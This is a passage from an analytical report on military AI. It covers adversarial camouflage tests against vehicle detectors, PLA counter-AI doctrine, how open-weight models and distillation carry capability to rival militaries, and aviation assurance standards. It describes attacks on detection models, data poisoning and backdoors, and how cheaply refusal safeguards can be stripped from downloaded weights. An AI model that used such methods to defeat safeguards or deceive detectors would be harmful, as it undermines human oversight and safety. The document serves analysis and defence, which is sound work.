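| YOLOv8 | 29.2 → 63.2 | 39.7 → 47.3 | 4.7 → 10.5 |
| YOLO11 | not given | not given | 4.4 → 7.4 |
| RT-DETR | 13.1 → 63.3 | 32.8 → 62.8 | 0.0 → 2.5 |
| SSD | not given | not given | 14.1 → 12.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | not given | not given | 13.6 → 10.4 |

The simulated test was harder, since YOLOv5 missed even the plain car more than a quarter of the time. A fairer comparison is the share of detections that the camouflage removed, which for YOLOv5 was about 43 per cent in simulation and 14 per cent on the real car.

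Two of the detectors missed the real car less often once it was camouflaged. Di and colleagues attribute this partly to changes in light and camera position during the week between the two sets of photographs. If such changes can lower the miss rate by 1 to 3 points, the rises of 3.0 points for YOLO11 and 2.5 for RT-DETR could also be chance. The 13-point rise for YOLOv5 is probably real. The scale model is an even worse guide, because YOLOv5 missed it less often with the camouflage while RT-DETR missed it nearly twice as often. Results on toy cars, including FCA's, probably deserve less weight for the same reason.

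The later versions of YOLO in Di and colleagues' test may have done better simply because they differ more from YOLOv3, the version that the pattern was tuned against. The pattern was also tuned on a different model of car. A pattern tuned against YOLO11 and fitted to the Peugeot might have worked better, but nobody has published that test. The result therefore doesn't establish that newer detectors are robust, although *TACO* (Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli, 2024), a Hungarian study of trucks, does report that better detectors are making attacks harder to develop.

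In fading evening light, YOLOv5 missed the camouflaged car only 7.6 per cent of the time, apparently because the camera could not pick up the fine pattern. The camouflage seemed to work better from above. In 26 pictures from a small drone, detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a bottle and a mobile phone. Di and colleagues suggest that an overhead camera captures mostly the roof, which carries the pattern, and hardly any of the wheels or grille.

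The drone pictures matter most to an army but are the weakest part of the paper. It gives no miss rates for them and no results for the plain car from the same height, even though detectors trained on everyday photographs may not recognise a plain Peugeot from above either.

### Chen's simulated air raid

Chen works at the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment and presented the 2022 paper at a workshop of an American computer-vision conference. In it, Chen follows an attack from finding the target to assessing the damage, and considers at which steps an altered surface could mislead the attacker's AI. Chen then tested the idea in a commercial wargame. The attacking side tries to bomb an airfield defended by F-22s, using reconnaissance satellites, an RQ-180 reconnaissance drone, an early-warning aircraft and F-35 fighters.

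In the first run, the airfield is undisguised. The drone finds it within a second, the F-35s destroy it, and the raid takes about six minutes without losing an aircraft. In the second run, the airfield carries adversarial patterns. The drone takes 358 seconds to detect it and can identify it only from about three nautical miles away, where air defences shoot the drone down. The attackers lose four aircraft in 31 minutes and give up.

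Chen assumed the patterns' effect on the detector rather than measuring it. The wargame has a setting for how fully the drone can detect the target, which Chen left at 1 in the first run and replaced with a random value between 0.1 and 0.9 in the second. The simulation therefore shows that a raid goes badly when reconnaissance fails, but not that painted patterns would make it fail. If every value in the range was equally likely, the average loss of detection was half. On the real Peugeot, YOLOv5 kept about 86 per cent of its detections, close to the mildest case that Chen allowed. Chen also ran each version only once, so chance could explain some of the difference between them.

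Chen's paper is more useful as evidence of how a Chinese defence researcher reads American work. Chen cites CAMOU and a 2018 study supported by the US Army Research Laboratory and the British defence ministry as signs that armed forces take the subject seriously. The Army's name on a paper partly confirms that interest to a rival, which a government might otherwise do only in private. But Chen also says that the CAMOU researchers put stickers on real vehicles, when the vehicles were simulated. A reader who makes that mistake will overrate the method, and Chen had no American tester at hand to correct it.

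### RAND's Jeep

The most sceptical study is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank. It examined whether an enemy could hide a valuable object from US forces searching for it with cameras, radar and intercepted signals, and concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Defense Department than academic research implies.

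The team attached printed patches to a Jeep and drove it around a remote property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. The researchers gave the attacker every advantage, including full knowledge of the three detection models. When they added the patches to the pictures digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, the patches confused the models at low altitude, but above roughly 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. RAND thinks a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work at the distances from which large surveillance aircraft operate.

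RAND adds that hiding a moving vehicle means fooling the detector in frame after frame. Even if a pattern worked in 99 per cent of video frames, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This calculation is too optimistic for the side with the camera because it treats each frame as independent. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next. The vehicle might stay hidden for a minute and then be visible for another.

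The study also compares these attacks with simpler tricks. In a test of disguising a speaker on an intercepted call, a sophisticated adversarial method cut a recognition system's accuracy from 82 to 70 per cent, while lowering the recording's sampling rate cut it to 32 per cent. On simulated radar images, metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detector's score from 57 to 32, but the detector scored 56 after the team retrained it on such images. The reflectors would also have drawn attention to the vehicles' location. IQT's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* makes a similar point about patches in overhead pictures, which may fool a detector but are easy to find.

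In one less reassuring RAND experiment, on a small set of everyday images, an attacker who knew everything about a model cut its accuracy from 73 per cent to 8, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18. RAND advises the Pentagon to protect its model parameters and training data. This makes sense because it forces the attacker to collect pictures and guess at the design, but in this experiment secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy.

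The 100-foot limit also depends on the camera and the size of the patch. It helps surveillance aircraft more than it helps a cheap attack drone that has to pick out a tank from just above the treetops. RAND left decoys for later work, partly because of its sponsor's preferences, so its conclusion covers only attempts to hide real tanks from a detector.

### What the PLA trains for

Counter-AI means deceiving, corrupting or overloading an opponent's AI systems, and by November 2025 it had become a regular subject of PLA writing and training. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a plan that a PLA Daily series had set out that May, with three targets. Forces can attack the opponent's data, for example by planting corrupted examples or changing how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors. They can attack the opponent's algorithms with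 inputs crafted to confuse them, and its computing power by striking data centres or flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise. PLA Daily recommended attacking all three at once.

CAMOU, FCA and the Xi'an test would help mainly with altering a vehicle's appearance, which is a small part of this plan. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists adversarial attacks among its techniques, along with polluted data and hidden backdoors. But in the exercise that Defense One describes in most detail, at the Zhurihe training ground, a commander used much older methods, setting out decoy guns and imitating the signatures of troops. The opposing force, using AI-assisted targeting, fired at the fakes and gave away its own positions. It lost more than half of its fire units. An air force drone regiment had already practised telling real targets from false ones in August 2023.

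Chinese companies' products support the same conclusion. They include camouflage nets, smoke generators, coatings that hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, and inflatable copies of radar vehicles with moving parts. A few firms sell software closer to the published research, which automatically builds inputs to fool a customer's model. Defense One notes that such software is marketed as defence but also gives its users practice in attacking an opponent's algorithms.

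None of this proves that the PLA has rejected adversarial patterns, since it might keep a working method secret. But the evidence fits RAND's finding that ordinary deception is often cheaper and more effective. It also shows a gap in RAND's study, which did not examine decoys, a method the PLA has practised.

### Attacker or defender

Here the attacker alters the vehicle and the defender runs the detector, and every modern army does both. Publication arguably favours the attacker, because papers and code supply a method for making new patterns as well as individual patterns, so a defender who learns to recognise one will soon meet another. The patterns also work against detectors they were not tuned to fool, at least in digital tests, where Fang and colleagues reduced such detectors' scores by 47 points or more. The defender also has to notice the attack before responding to it, and Zhang,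 Hartnett and colleagues say this can depend on luck.

The defender can usually respond faster, though. RAND estimates that a software update takes hours once someone has written it, although writing it can take days or weeks. Making and fitting the film for a single Peugeot took about a week, and an army might have hundreds of tanks to cover. The defender can also test its system against the published attacks before a war. The attacker has little chance to rehearse, because the enemy's detector is secret and a pattern that works on free software may fail against it.

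On this evidence, the papers probably help a defender who tests and retrains more than they help an attacker, but they don't help a defender who skips the tests. The Xi'an paper, for example, came from a PLA institute, but its measurement of how poorly one such camouflage carried over to a real car is freely available to every country that runs detectors, including the United States.

A proper trial would have to use military vehicles and a military detector, and would count whether a drone finds the vehicle during a whole pass, not in a single photograph. Testers would run it four times, varying which side may use the published research. The vehicle's owner would have ordinary nets in every case, since no army leaves its tanks bare. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

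| Who uses the papers | Passes in which the drone finds the tank |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 90% |
| Only the tank's owner | 60% |
| Only the drone's owner | 91% |
| Both sides | 85% |

Both sides can read a published paper, and if both act on it, the drop is from 90 to 85, a small gain for the attacker. If that second figure were 91, publication would help the defender. People who worry about publication tend to have in mind the drop from 90 to 60, which applies only if the drone's owner ignores the research.

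Telling 85 percent from 90 percent with reasonable confidence would take nearly 700 independent passes in each of the two conditions, far more than anyone has published. Testers would need to fly the passes in matched weather and at several heights, and repeat them with decoys. They would also need a real military detector and pictures of real targets. Armed forces keep these secret, so an army that ran the trial would be unlikely to publish the result.

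## What open-weight models and model outputs carry to a rival military

A rival military can acquire abilities more easily from a released model than from a paper. If it downloads an open-weight model, it has working software the same day, possibly without the developer's knowledge, whereas after reading a paper on camouflage it still has to print the film and fit it to a vehicle. Only part of the model's safety transfers with the download, because much of what gives a developer confidence in a model is not in the file.

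### What comes with the download

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they hold whatever the model has learned to do. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as help with breaking into a power station's computers, and this behaviour comes with the download. So do habits that nobody wanted, like the flattery that worried PLA Daily in June. A joint report of November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party points out that users can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, and that the resulting models and products will carry the original's training and behaviour. The committees were worried about American companies using Chinese models, but the same is true when a Chinese ministry uses an American one.

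Refusals are the best-known safety feature of civilian models, but a military that obtains a model's weights can remove them. The committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one powerful Chinese open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing. A military may remove refusals before it changes anything else, because its officers need answers to questions that a civilian model might refuse, such as where an air defence system is weak.

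Other safeguards are separate from the weights. A company that hosts its own model can run filters, which are programs that check questions and answers, and can close the accounts of people who misuse the service. Developers may publish filters, test questions and documentation with an open-weight model, but anyone who downloads it can ignore these and the licence. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that researchers from institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science had built a military tool, ChatBIT, on Meta's open-weight Llama model. Meta said the PLA was not authorised to use Llama, but it could not take the model back.

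The developer usually withholds the training data, most of its internal test results and its records of how the model fails in daily use. Without these, the model is much harder to test. If it scores 95 per cent on a set of questions, for example, a tester who can't see the training data doesn't know whether those questions were in it.

A Chinese officer might get some of this from a Chinese company. The two committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, several times, most recently in August. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that the committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. If they discussed test results, the unit may know things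 about GLM that it could not learn from downloading the model, and it would be very unlikely to get similar meetings at Meta.

### What distillation copies

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers send the teacher thousands of questions, collect the answers, and adjust the student until it answers in much the same way. If they have the teacher's weights, they can also see the probability it gave each possible answer. A rating of 70 per cent tank and 25 per cent lorry shows how alike the two look in a picture, which the answer "tank" alone would not. Engineers working from a hosted chatbot generally see only its text, so they often ask it to write out its reasoning.

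Baptista's review for Reuters covers more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more military-linked cases. Cheung thinks Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning of Western models, which is harder to teach than right answers.

In one case, researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which does intelligence and cyber work in Beijing, wanted a model to process sensitive military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run entirely inside military networks.

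Suppose the unit collected 50,000 code summaries from GPT-3.5 to train the student model. GPT-3.5 would refuse hardly any requests to summarise code, so the training data would contain almost no refusals for the student to imitate. If 3 per cent of the summaries misdescribed the code, however, the student would learn from 1,500 wrong examples, and the unit could find them only by checking the summaries itself.

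Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a model that sorts social media posts for monitoring and censorship. Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, told Reuters that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards. That loss would make little difference here, because the model only sorts posts and does not answer requests that it could refuse.

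| | Downloading the weights | Training a student on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | All of them | Mainly those that the questions drew on |
| Refusals | Included, but cheap to remove | Few, unless the questions provoked them |
| Mistakes and bad habits | Included | Those that appear in the collected answers |
| Filters | Only if the developer publishes them | Not included |
| Test questions and documentation | Only if the developer publishes them | They describe the teacher, not the student |
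| Training data and internal test results | Usually not included | Not included |
| Monitoring by the developer | Ends with the download | Covers the questions put to the teacher, not the student's later use |

The review is good evidence that military-linked researchers use American outputs, but weaker evidence that they are getting the best American AI. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Haiku was the smallest model in its family. Some of the distillation may not involve an American model. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model enough to fit on a drone, and Reuters does not mention a foreign teacher model.

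Shrinking a model this way produces a different model. The large model's trial results don't apply to the small one, so somebody has to test it separately.

The PLA may also gain the abilities of American models indirectly. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale and releasing the results as open-weight models, which the PLA can download like anyone else. Beijing rejects the accusation, and the start-up Moonshot denied that it had built its Kimi K3 model this way. If the officials are right, the abilities of these Chinese models may come partly from American ones, but any safety training is largely the Chinese companies' own work.

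### What the PLA has asked to buy

The PLA's own procurement notices are the clearest sign that it wants these models. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), released with the Homeland Security Committee on 20 November, cites several, and Prokerala gives the details. In October 2024 the military sought Zhipu's GLM models for an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command information system that would support development work with both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A project in May required DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to work without internet access. In July the military asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help doctors with medical records and clinical decisions, and for DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" on a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems.

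A procurement notice records what a unit wanted, but the unit may never have found a supplier, accepted the product or used it. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled a PLA tender for AI-powered robot dogs, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, treat thousands of such requests as evidence of the PLA's priorities and ambitions.

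Counting notices can also overstate the number of projects. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a March 2025 request from a unit in Anhui for a cyber range with DeepSeek, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The July notice in the House report used the same two phrases. The two notices could be for separate projects or for two stages of the same one.

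The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that several defence companies had won contracts to develop AI tools for the armed forces, and that dozens of procurement documents over six months in 2025 were for tools based on DeepSeek. At least one PLA unit is very likely using such a tool by now.

Reported results need more caution. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. The Taipei Times (2025) noted that Reuters could not verify this claim. Even if it is true, a system that assesses scenarios 3,600 times faster than human planners can also produce wrong assessments that much faster.

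The demand for offline models makes sense for secrecy, since no query leaves the building, but running offline makes assurance harder. A company that hosts a model can notice when thousands of users hit the same fault and correct it. On an isolated network, the PLA has to collect its own failure reports and make its own repairs, and it learns nothing from failures on other networks.

### Do Chinese military researchers test what they adopt?

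Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, found repeated warnings about the risks of generative AI in papers by PLA researchers. In a 2024 paper on adapting Llama for intelligence work, PLA researchers said that current language models invented facts too often for direct use on open-source intelligence, and offered their specialised version as an improvement. Other researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. Haver also found PLA researchers studying how the American military applies generative AI to intelligence, probably to copy what works.

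Work on hardening the models is harder to find. In January 2026, researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University published a paper on "data-free distillation", a way of copying what a model can do without access to its parameters. They proposed defences that mask the information a model gives away in its answers. This is real security research, and it suggests that the PLA now has models it wants to stop others from copying. The defences protect a model's owner against theft, but the model may still make errors such as reporting an enemy brigade that does not exist.

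The Reuters review does not describe any PLA team running open safety tools, such as published test suites, on a model it has adopted. This is at most weak evidence that no team does so, because the reporters were looking for distillation, and a military has little reason to publish tests of its own intelligence software.

In June 2026 Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer at the Chengdu institute that designed China's J-20 stealth fighter, published a paper on the false facts that language models can introduce into defence intelligence. It appeared in *Information Studies: Theory & Application*, a journal run by the state arms maker Norinco. The South China Morning Post reported on the paper in August, and MiGFlug's *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026) summarises that report. Zhang considers language models useful for searching large volumes of data and analysing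 weapons, but warns that they can invent an aircraft's length, payload or combat radius, and get a radar's range and frequency bands wrong. Designers start from a picture of the enemy's radars, so a false figure could lead them to shape an aircraft against a threat that does not exist.

According to SecurityLab's *Галлюцинации ИИ добрались до военной авиации* (2026), a Russian account, the paper's other examples include flight routes beyond the aircraft's range and made-up military bases, units or troop movements. The proposed remedies include connecting models to verified military databases and writing more precise questions. Civilian engineers use both techniques widely, so Zhang may well have learned them from open sources. Neither account mentions a measured error rate for any model the institute uses.

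Researchers at the Academy of Military Science had already discussed the reliability of generative AI in the same journal in November 2023. Knowledge of the problem had therefore been circulating in Chinese defence research for more than two years before an aircraft designer explained it again.

### Thirty radar figures

An aircraft institute might adopt a civilian model that refused 99 per cent of requests for dangerous help in published tests. Even if accurate, that figure is irrelevant to a designer who wants to know the range of a foreign radar.

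The designer asks the model for 30 such figures. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, independent of the others. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21 per cent. So about four times in five, the picture of the enemy will contain at least one false figure that looks just like the others.

The institute follows the advice and connects the model to a verified database. If the database covers 24 of the 30 figures and catches every error among them, six figures remain unchecked. The chance that at least one of those is wrong is about 26 per cent. The real risk is probably higher, because the radars missing from the database are likely to be obscure ones that also appear less often in the model's training data.

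The institute can't know that the error rate is 5 per cent until it has asked the model several hundred radar questions whose answers it already knows. The procedure is simple and public, but the answers are secret, so the model's developer could not have run this test before release, and no open test suite contains it. Civilian safety training might raise the error rate if it has taught the model to be helpful and supply a number where "unknown" would be the right answer.

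### Capability without assurance

This evidence favours the view that openness gives away too much capability, though the PLA gets that capability more from released models and purchased outputs than from safety research. Washington probably couldn't do much about this now by restricting American open-weight models, because a PLA unit that can name four Chinese model families in one project would only be inconvenienced by losing access to the next Llama.

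The evidence suggests that open publication is not enough for assurance. Chinese defence researchers have the models and understand the danger of invented facts, but the models don't come with tests that would show whether they are fit for a particular military job. That gives some support to those who want governments to share more. American testers could explain how they choose the questions, how many they need and which failures they log, without revealing any radar figures.

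There may be reason not to share lessons from AI testing, because a lesson that helps a Chinese general's staff catch an invented American troop movement would also help the designers in Chengdu catch a false figure for an American radar.

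## What international standards and civil aviation guidance teach any air force

An air force that has downloaded a model still has to decide whether to trust it in an aircraft. Research papers give limited help because each usually presents only one method. Standards bodies and civil aviation regulators publish the process around the methods, including what evidence a developer must produce, in what order, and who checks it. Any air force can read this material, and China helps write some of it.

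### How SC 42 works

The international committee on AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42. It belongs jointly to ISO and the IEC, two standards organisations in Geneva. It works on basic AI standards, data and trustworthiness, and advises other committees that write standards for AI applications (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Its members are countries, each represented by its national standards body, which gathers experts at home in a "mirror committee", agrees a position and sends delegates. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat.

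A standard starts as a proposal. If enough countries support it and offer experts, a working group writes drafts, and the national bodies comment until the text is ready for a formal vote. Each participating country has one vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

The committee's standard on proving that neural networks are robust went through this process. ISO/IEC (2022) put the draft to a twelve-week vote that opened on 12 July 2022. Nine days later Britain's standards body, BSI, listed it publicly as *Draft BS ENISO/IEC 24029-2 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022). The finished standard came out in August 2023, so outsiders had about a year's notice of its contents.

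Delegates see much more than buyers of the finished standard, who get only the final wording. SC 42's working documents, which require an ISO account to open, include early drafts and other countries' comments. A national body normally gives a reason for each comment and proposes new wording, so a delegate can find out which tests another country considered too weak and what it wanted instead. ISO's committees on aircraft and on uncrewed aircraft can also read these documents, and some have become public. An Indian government website, for instance, carries ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

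CESI, an electronics standards institute under the industry ministry, runs the secretariat of China's mirror committee. The committee's December 2025 meeting drew more than 400 people from government agencies, companies and universities, according to SESEC (2026), a European office that follows Chinese standards work. It was the committee's second week of meetings that year, after one in Beijing in July, which SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) describes. A smaller group manages China's work with SC 42 itself. CESI leads it, with deputies from Tsinghua University and the telecoms company ZTE, according to SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Basic Standards Working Group*.

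Chinese experts also hold posts in JTC 1, the joint committee for information technology that SC 42 reports to. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* lists a Chinese chair for the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces and a Chinese convenor for the advisory group that coordinates work on uncrewed aircraft. Another Chinese expert represents JTC 1 to ISO's committee on uncrewed aircraft. At the same meeting, China promoted a new link between JTC 1 and another joint committee, and a Chinese expert was appointed to run it.

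China has clearly taken the first two of the four steps between publication and military use of SC 42's standards. It has access to the material, and hundreds of people there have noticed it. Delegates who have argued over the wording of a draft probably understand it too. Whether the PLA uses any of it is unclear, because "government agencies" could include a military office or mean only civilian ministries.

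Beijing would learn little from an American briefing on SC 42's standards, because China helped write them. American experts sit on the same committee, and American export rules make some allowance for standards work, so the two countries already discuss the technical side of AI robustness without a summit to arrange it.

### Robustness in 23 pages

SC 42's documents on trustworthiness include an overview of the subject, guidance on managing risk, and a standard for how an organisation should run its AI work. They mostly cover responsibilities and vocabulary. The most technical material on robustness is in the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Part 1, a 2021 report, gives an overview of the methods and sorts them into statistical, formal and empirical. The 23-page second part covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods (ISO/IEC, 2023).

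A formal method is a mathematical proof about every input in a stated range, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Suppose one small part of a runway-detection network calculates a score by doubling the contrast at the runway's edge and subtracting the glare. On a normal approach, the contrast is between 0.4 and 0.5 and the glare is between 0.1 and 0.3, so the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the software counts any score above 0.4 as a runway, it will detect the runway in every possible picture within those ranges.

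A real network repeats sums like this through many layers, with millions of numbers. The simplest proof methods assume the worst at each layer, even when the worst cases can't all happen together, so the calculated range keeps widening. The proof can then fail even though the network is sound. More exact methods avoid some of this but take far more computing.

The engineer also has to state the range mathematically. This is easy for a limit such as "no pixel changes by more than 2 per cent", but nobody has a formula for everything a tank crew might paint on a turret.

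The 23-page standard gives an engineer a method for organising this work but little else, and the choice of range, proof software and pass mark depends on the system. A military can easily afford the ISO/IEC document, which one shop sells for $193. India and Denmark have adopted the text unchanged as national standards.

A definition, such as the one the European Defence Agency borrowed, is the easiest thing to take from a standard. An engineer with the whole 24029 series would know what kind of proof to attempt but would still have to build nearly all of it.

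### What the aviation authorities have published

Civil aviation guidance goes further, because a regulator eventually has to approve or refuse a particular aircraft. Developers of conventional flight software write requirements for what it must do, and a reviewer can trace each piece of code back to one of them. Reviewers can't do this with a neural network, because training sets millions of numbers and no one can say which requirement any one of them serves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of the older software standards to this shift from requirements to data.

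The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "learning assurance", a set of planned checks on the data, the training and the result, to replace the trace from requirement to code that machine learning lacks. Issue 02 of its 283-page concept paper on machine learning describes the approach and includes worked cases, such as a visual landing system from the company Daedalean. The paper covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. It is guidance and not yet regulation, but applicants can already use it to prepare for certification.

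In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and to "advanced automation", where the human may be far away or absent. EASA is writing the rules themselves separately. It published its first proposal in November 2025 and was still preparing replies to public comments in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. Because EASA based this work on Issue 02, anyone who read that paper in March 2024 had a good idea of the coming rules some 20 months before the first proposal.

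The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published less detail. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The agency favours starting with limited uses and relying on industry standards where they exist. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA said their leaders would regularly review joint work on certification, flight deck automation and data-sharing, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026).

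The main industry standard is a joint document called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Companies, regulators and universities have worked on it since 2019 through SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards. Progress has been slow, and the first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting. The two bodies were then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE has since listed the document as a draft with a target of 31 December.

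| Document | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Usable guidance since March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA's first rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March, replies pending in September |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024, a plan without detailed requirements |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, due at the end of the year |

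Non-members could register to read the draft standard when EUROCAE opened it for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In one of EUROCAE's videos about the standard, *AI in Aviation* (2025), experts from EASA, Airbus and the contractor KBR explain how it corresponds to EASA's concept paper and how to define a system's operating environment. Viewers can't ask questions, but the video is closer to teaching than most testing manuals are.

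### A runway detector, step by step

A runway detector marks the runway in images from a camera on the aircraft, and other software uses those marks to work out the aircraft's position. Runway detection is a convenient example because researchers have published the data, the operating conditions and several attempts at assurance.

The team first defines the conditions in which the detector has to work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) does this for a runway detector. The aircraft must be landing in daylight and clear weather. The runway must have distinctive markings and be entirely in the picture. Fixed ranges for six numbers limit the aircraft's position and orientation to a cone of normal approaches. Only one runway may fit the aircraft's position, because at an airport with two parallel runways the detector could correctly detect a runway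 and still guide the aircraft to the wrong one.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes how to derive a system's operating conditions from data when engineers don't know them in advance. This could suit an air force with years of flight recordings and no written description of what they cover.

Next, the team needs correctly labelled pictures that cover the whole cone without including too many easy cases. It also has to keep the test pictures separate from the training pictures. Two frames from the same landing are nearly identical, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the detector can pass by remembering the airport. The monitoring study therefore assigns whole runways at random to either training or testing, so that every test runway is new to the detector.

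This kind of leak may have raised the tank-finding drone's score of 95 in 100. If its test pictures came from the same training ground as the pictures it learned from, the score may partly measure how well it recognizes the trees there.

A network that is too simple will miss runways that look at all unusual, while one that is too flexible will memorise the training pictures, including their incidental details. The team has to choose between designs, record the settings and data it used, and then freeze the model. Engineers can then treat the frozen model as software that is either qualified or not. The first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324 covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and don't change in service.

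The team then verifies the frozen model on the runways it held back. A good average is not enough, because the errors may all fall in one part of the cone, such as steep approaches at the greatest distance. EASA also expects evidence about abnormal and borderline cases, some of which is still hard to produce. Its guidance requires a system to build and monitor its own representation of the situation, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes how to show this for neural networks as an open technical problem. The study proposes, as a minimum test, that the model must keep content separate from style. For a runway, the content would be the position of its corners, and the style would include the light and the colour of the grass. The model's answer should depend largely on the content.

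EASA can require a kind of evidence before anyone knows a good way to supply it, so a Chinese reader of its guidance faces the same unsolved problem as a European one.

After that, the team has to verify the detector again on the aircraft's hardware. The onboard computer is usually smaller than the one used for training, so engineers often compress the model and round its numbers. The compressed version may give different results near the edge of a runway or run too slowly. ARP6983 / ED-324 addresses this by treating the model, the data processing it needs, and the hardware or software that runs them as a single unit for assurance.

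Monitoring continues once the system is in service. One monitor can check the operating conditions, for example by rejecting the detector's output in fog. Another can check for strange outputs, such as a runway position that jumps sideways between frames. The interpretability study adds a monitor for the model's internal representation, which may look unfamiliar even when the weather is fine and the output seems plausible. Somebody also has to collect failures from the whole fleet and decide when the model needs retraining. A military that runs its models on isolated networks will find this step the hardest to copy.

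### How much a clean test record proves

If the detector passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n*. For 10,000 test pictures, the limit is 0.03 per cent.

This depends heavily on the tests being independent. If the 10,000 pictures show only 100 runways, and a detector that handles one picture of a runway usually handles the rest, the team has run closer to 100 tests. The limit then rises a hundredfold, to about 3 per cent.

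Under certification guidance for large airliners, a "major" failure, which significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Proving that rate by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous flight. The first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324 is meant to cover failures no more serious than these.

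Developers instead combine the detector with a monitor that checks it. Suppose the aircraft makes one approach per flight hour, the detector is badly wrong once in 1,000 approaches, and the monitor catches 99 of every 100 such errors. One error then gets through every 100,000 flight hours, which just meets the target. Testing also becomes manageable. About 3,000 approaches without an error would support the detector's figure, and the monitor's figure would require testers to provoke about 300 errors and the monitor to catch them all.

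But multiplying the rates works only if the monitor fails independently of the detector. If low sun dazzles both, causing the monitor to miss half of the detector's errors, the combined rate is one in 2,000. Much of the argument in an assurance case is about whether failures are independent, which no formula can determine.

An air force could use all of this for a drone that looks for tanks, because the arithmetic and the reason for splitting the data by place are the same. It would have to choose its own acceptable failure rate, since no civil regulator has had to decide how often a drone may mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank. The standard's limit on severity would also be an obstacle. Picking a target for a warhead would presumably rank well above "major", so the first issue would exclude the function that most needs assurance.

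### Who could be using it

EU aviation law exempts military aircraft, so no air force has to follow EASA's guidance, but European defence officials are taking a similar approach. An annex to the European Defence Agency working group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* sets out a ten-step process for establishing that an AI system is trustworthy and describes commercial tools for doing so. The similarity is reasonable evidence that the civil approach makes sense to military engineers.

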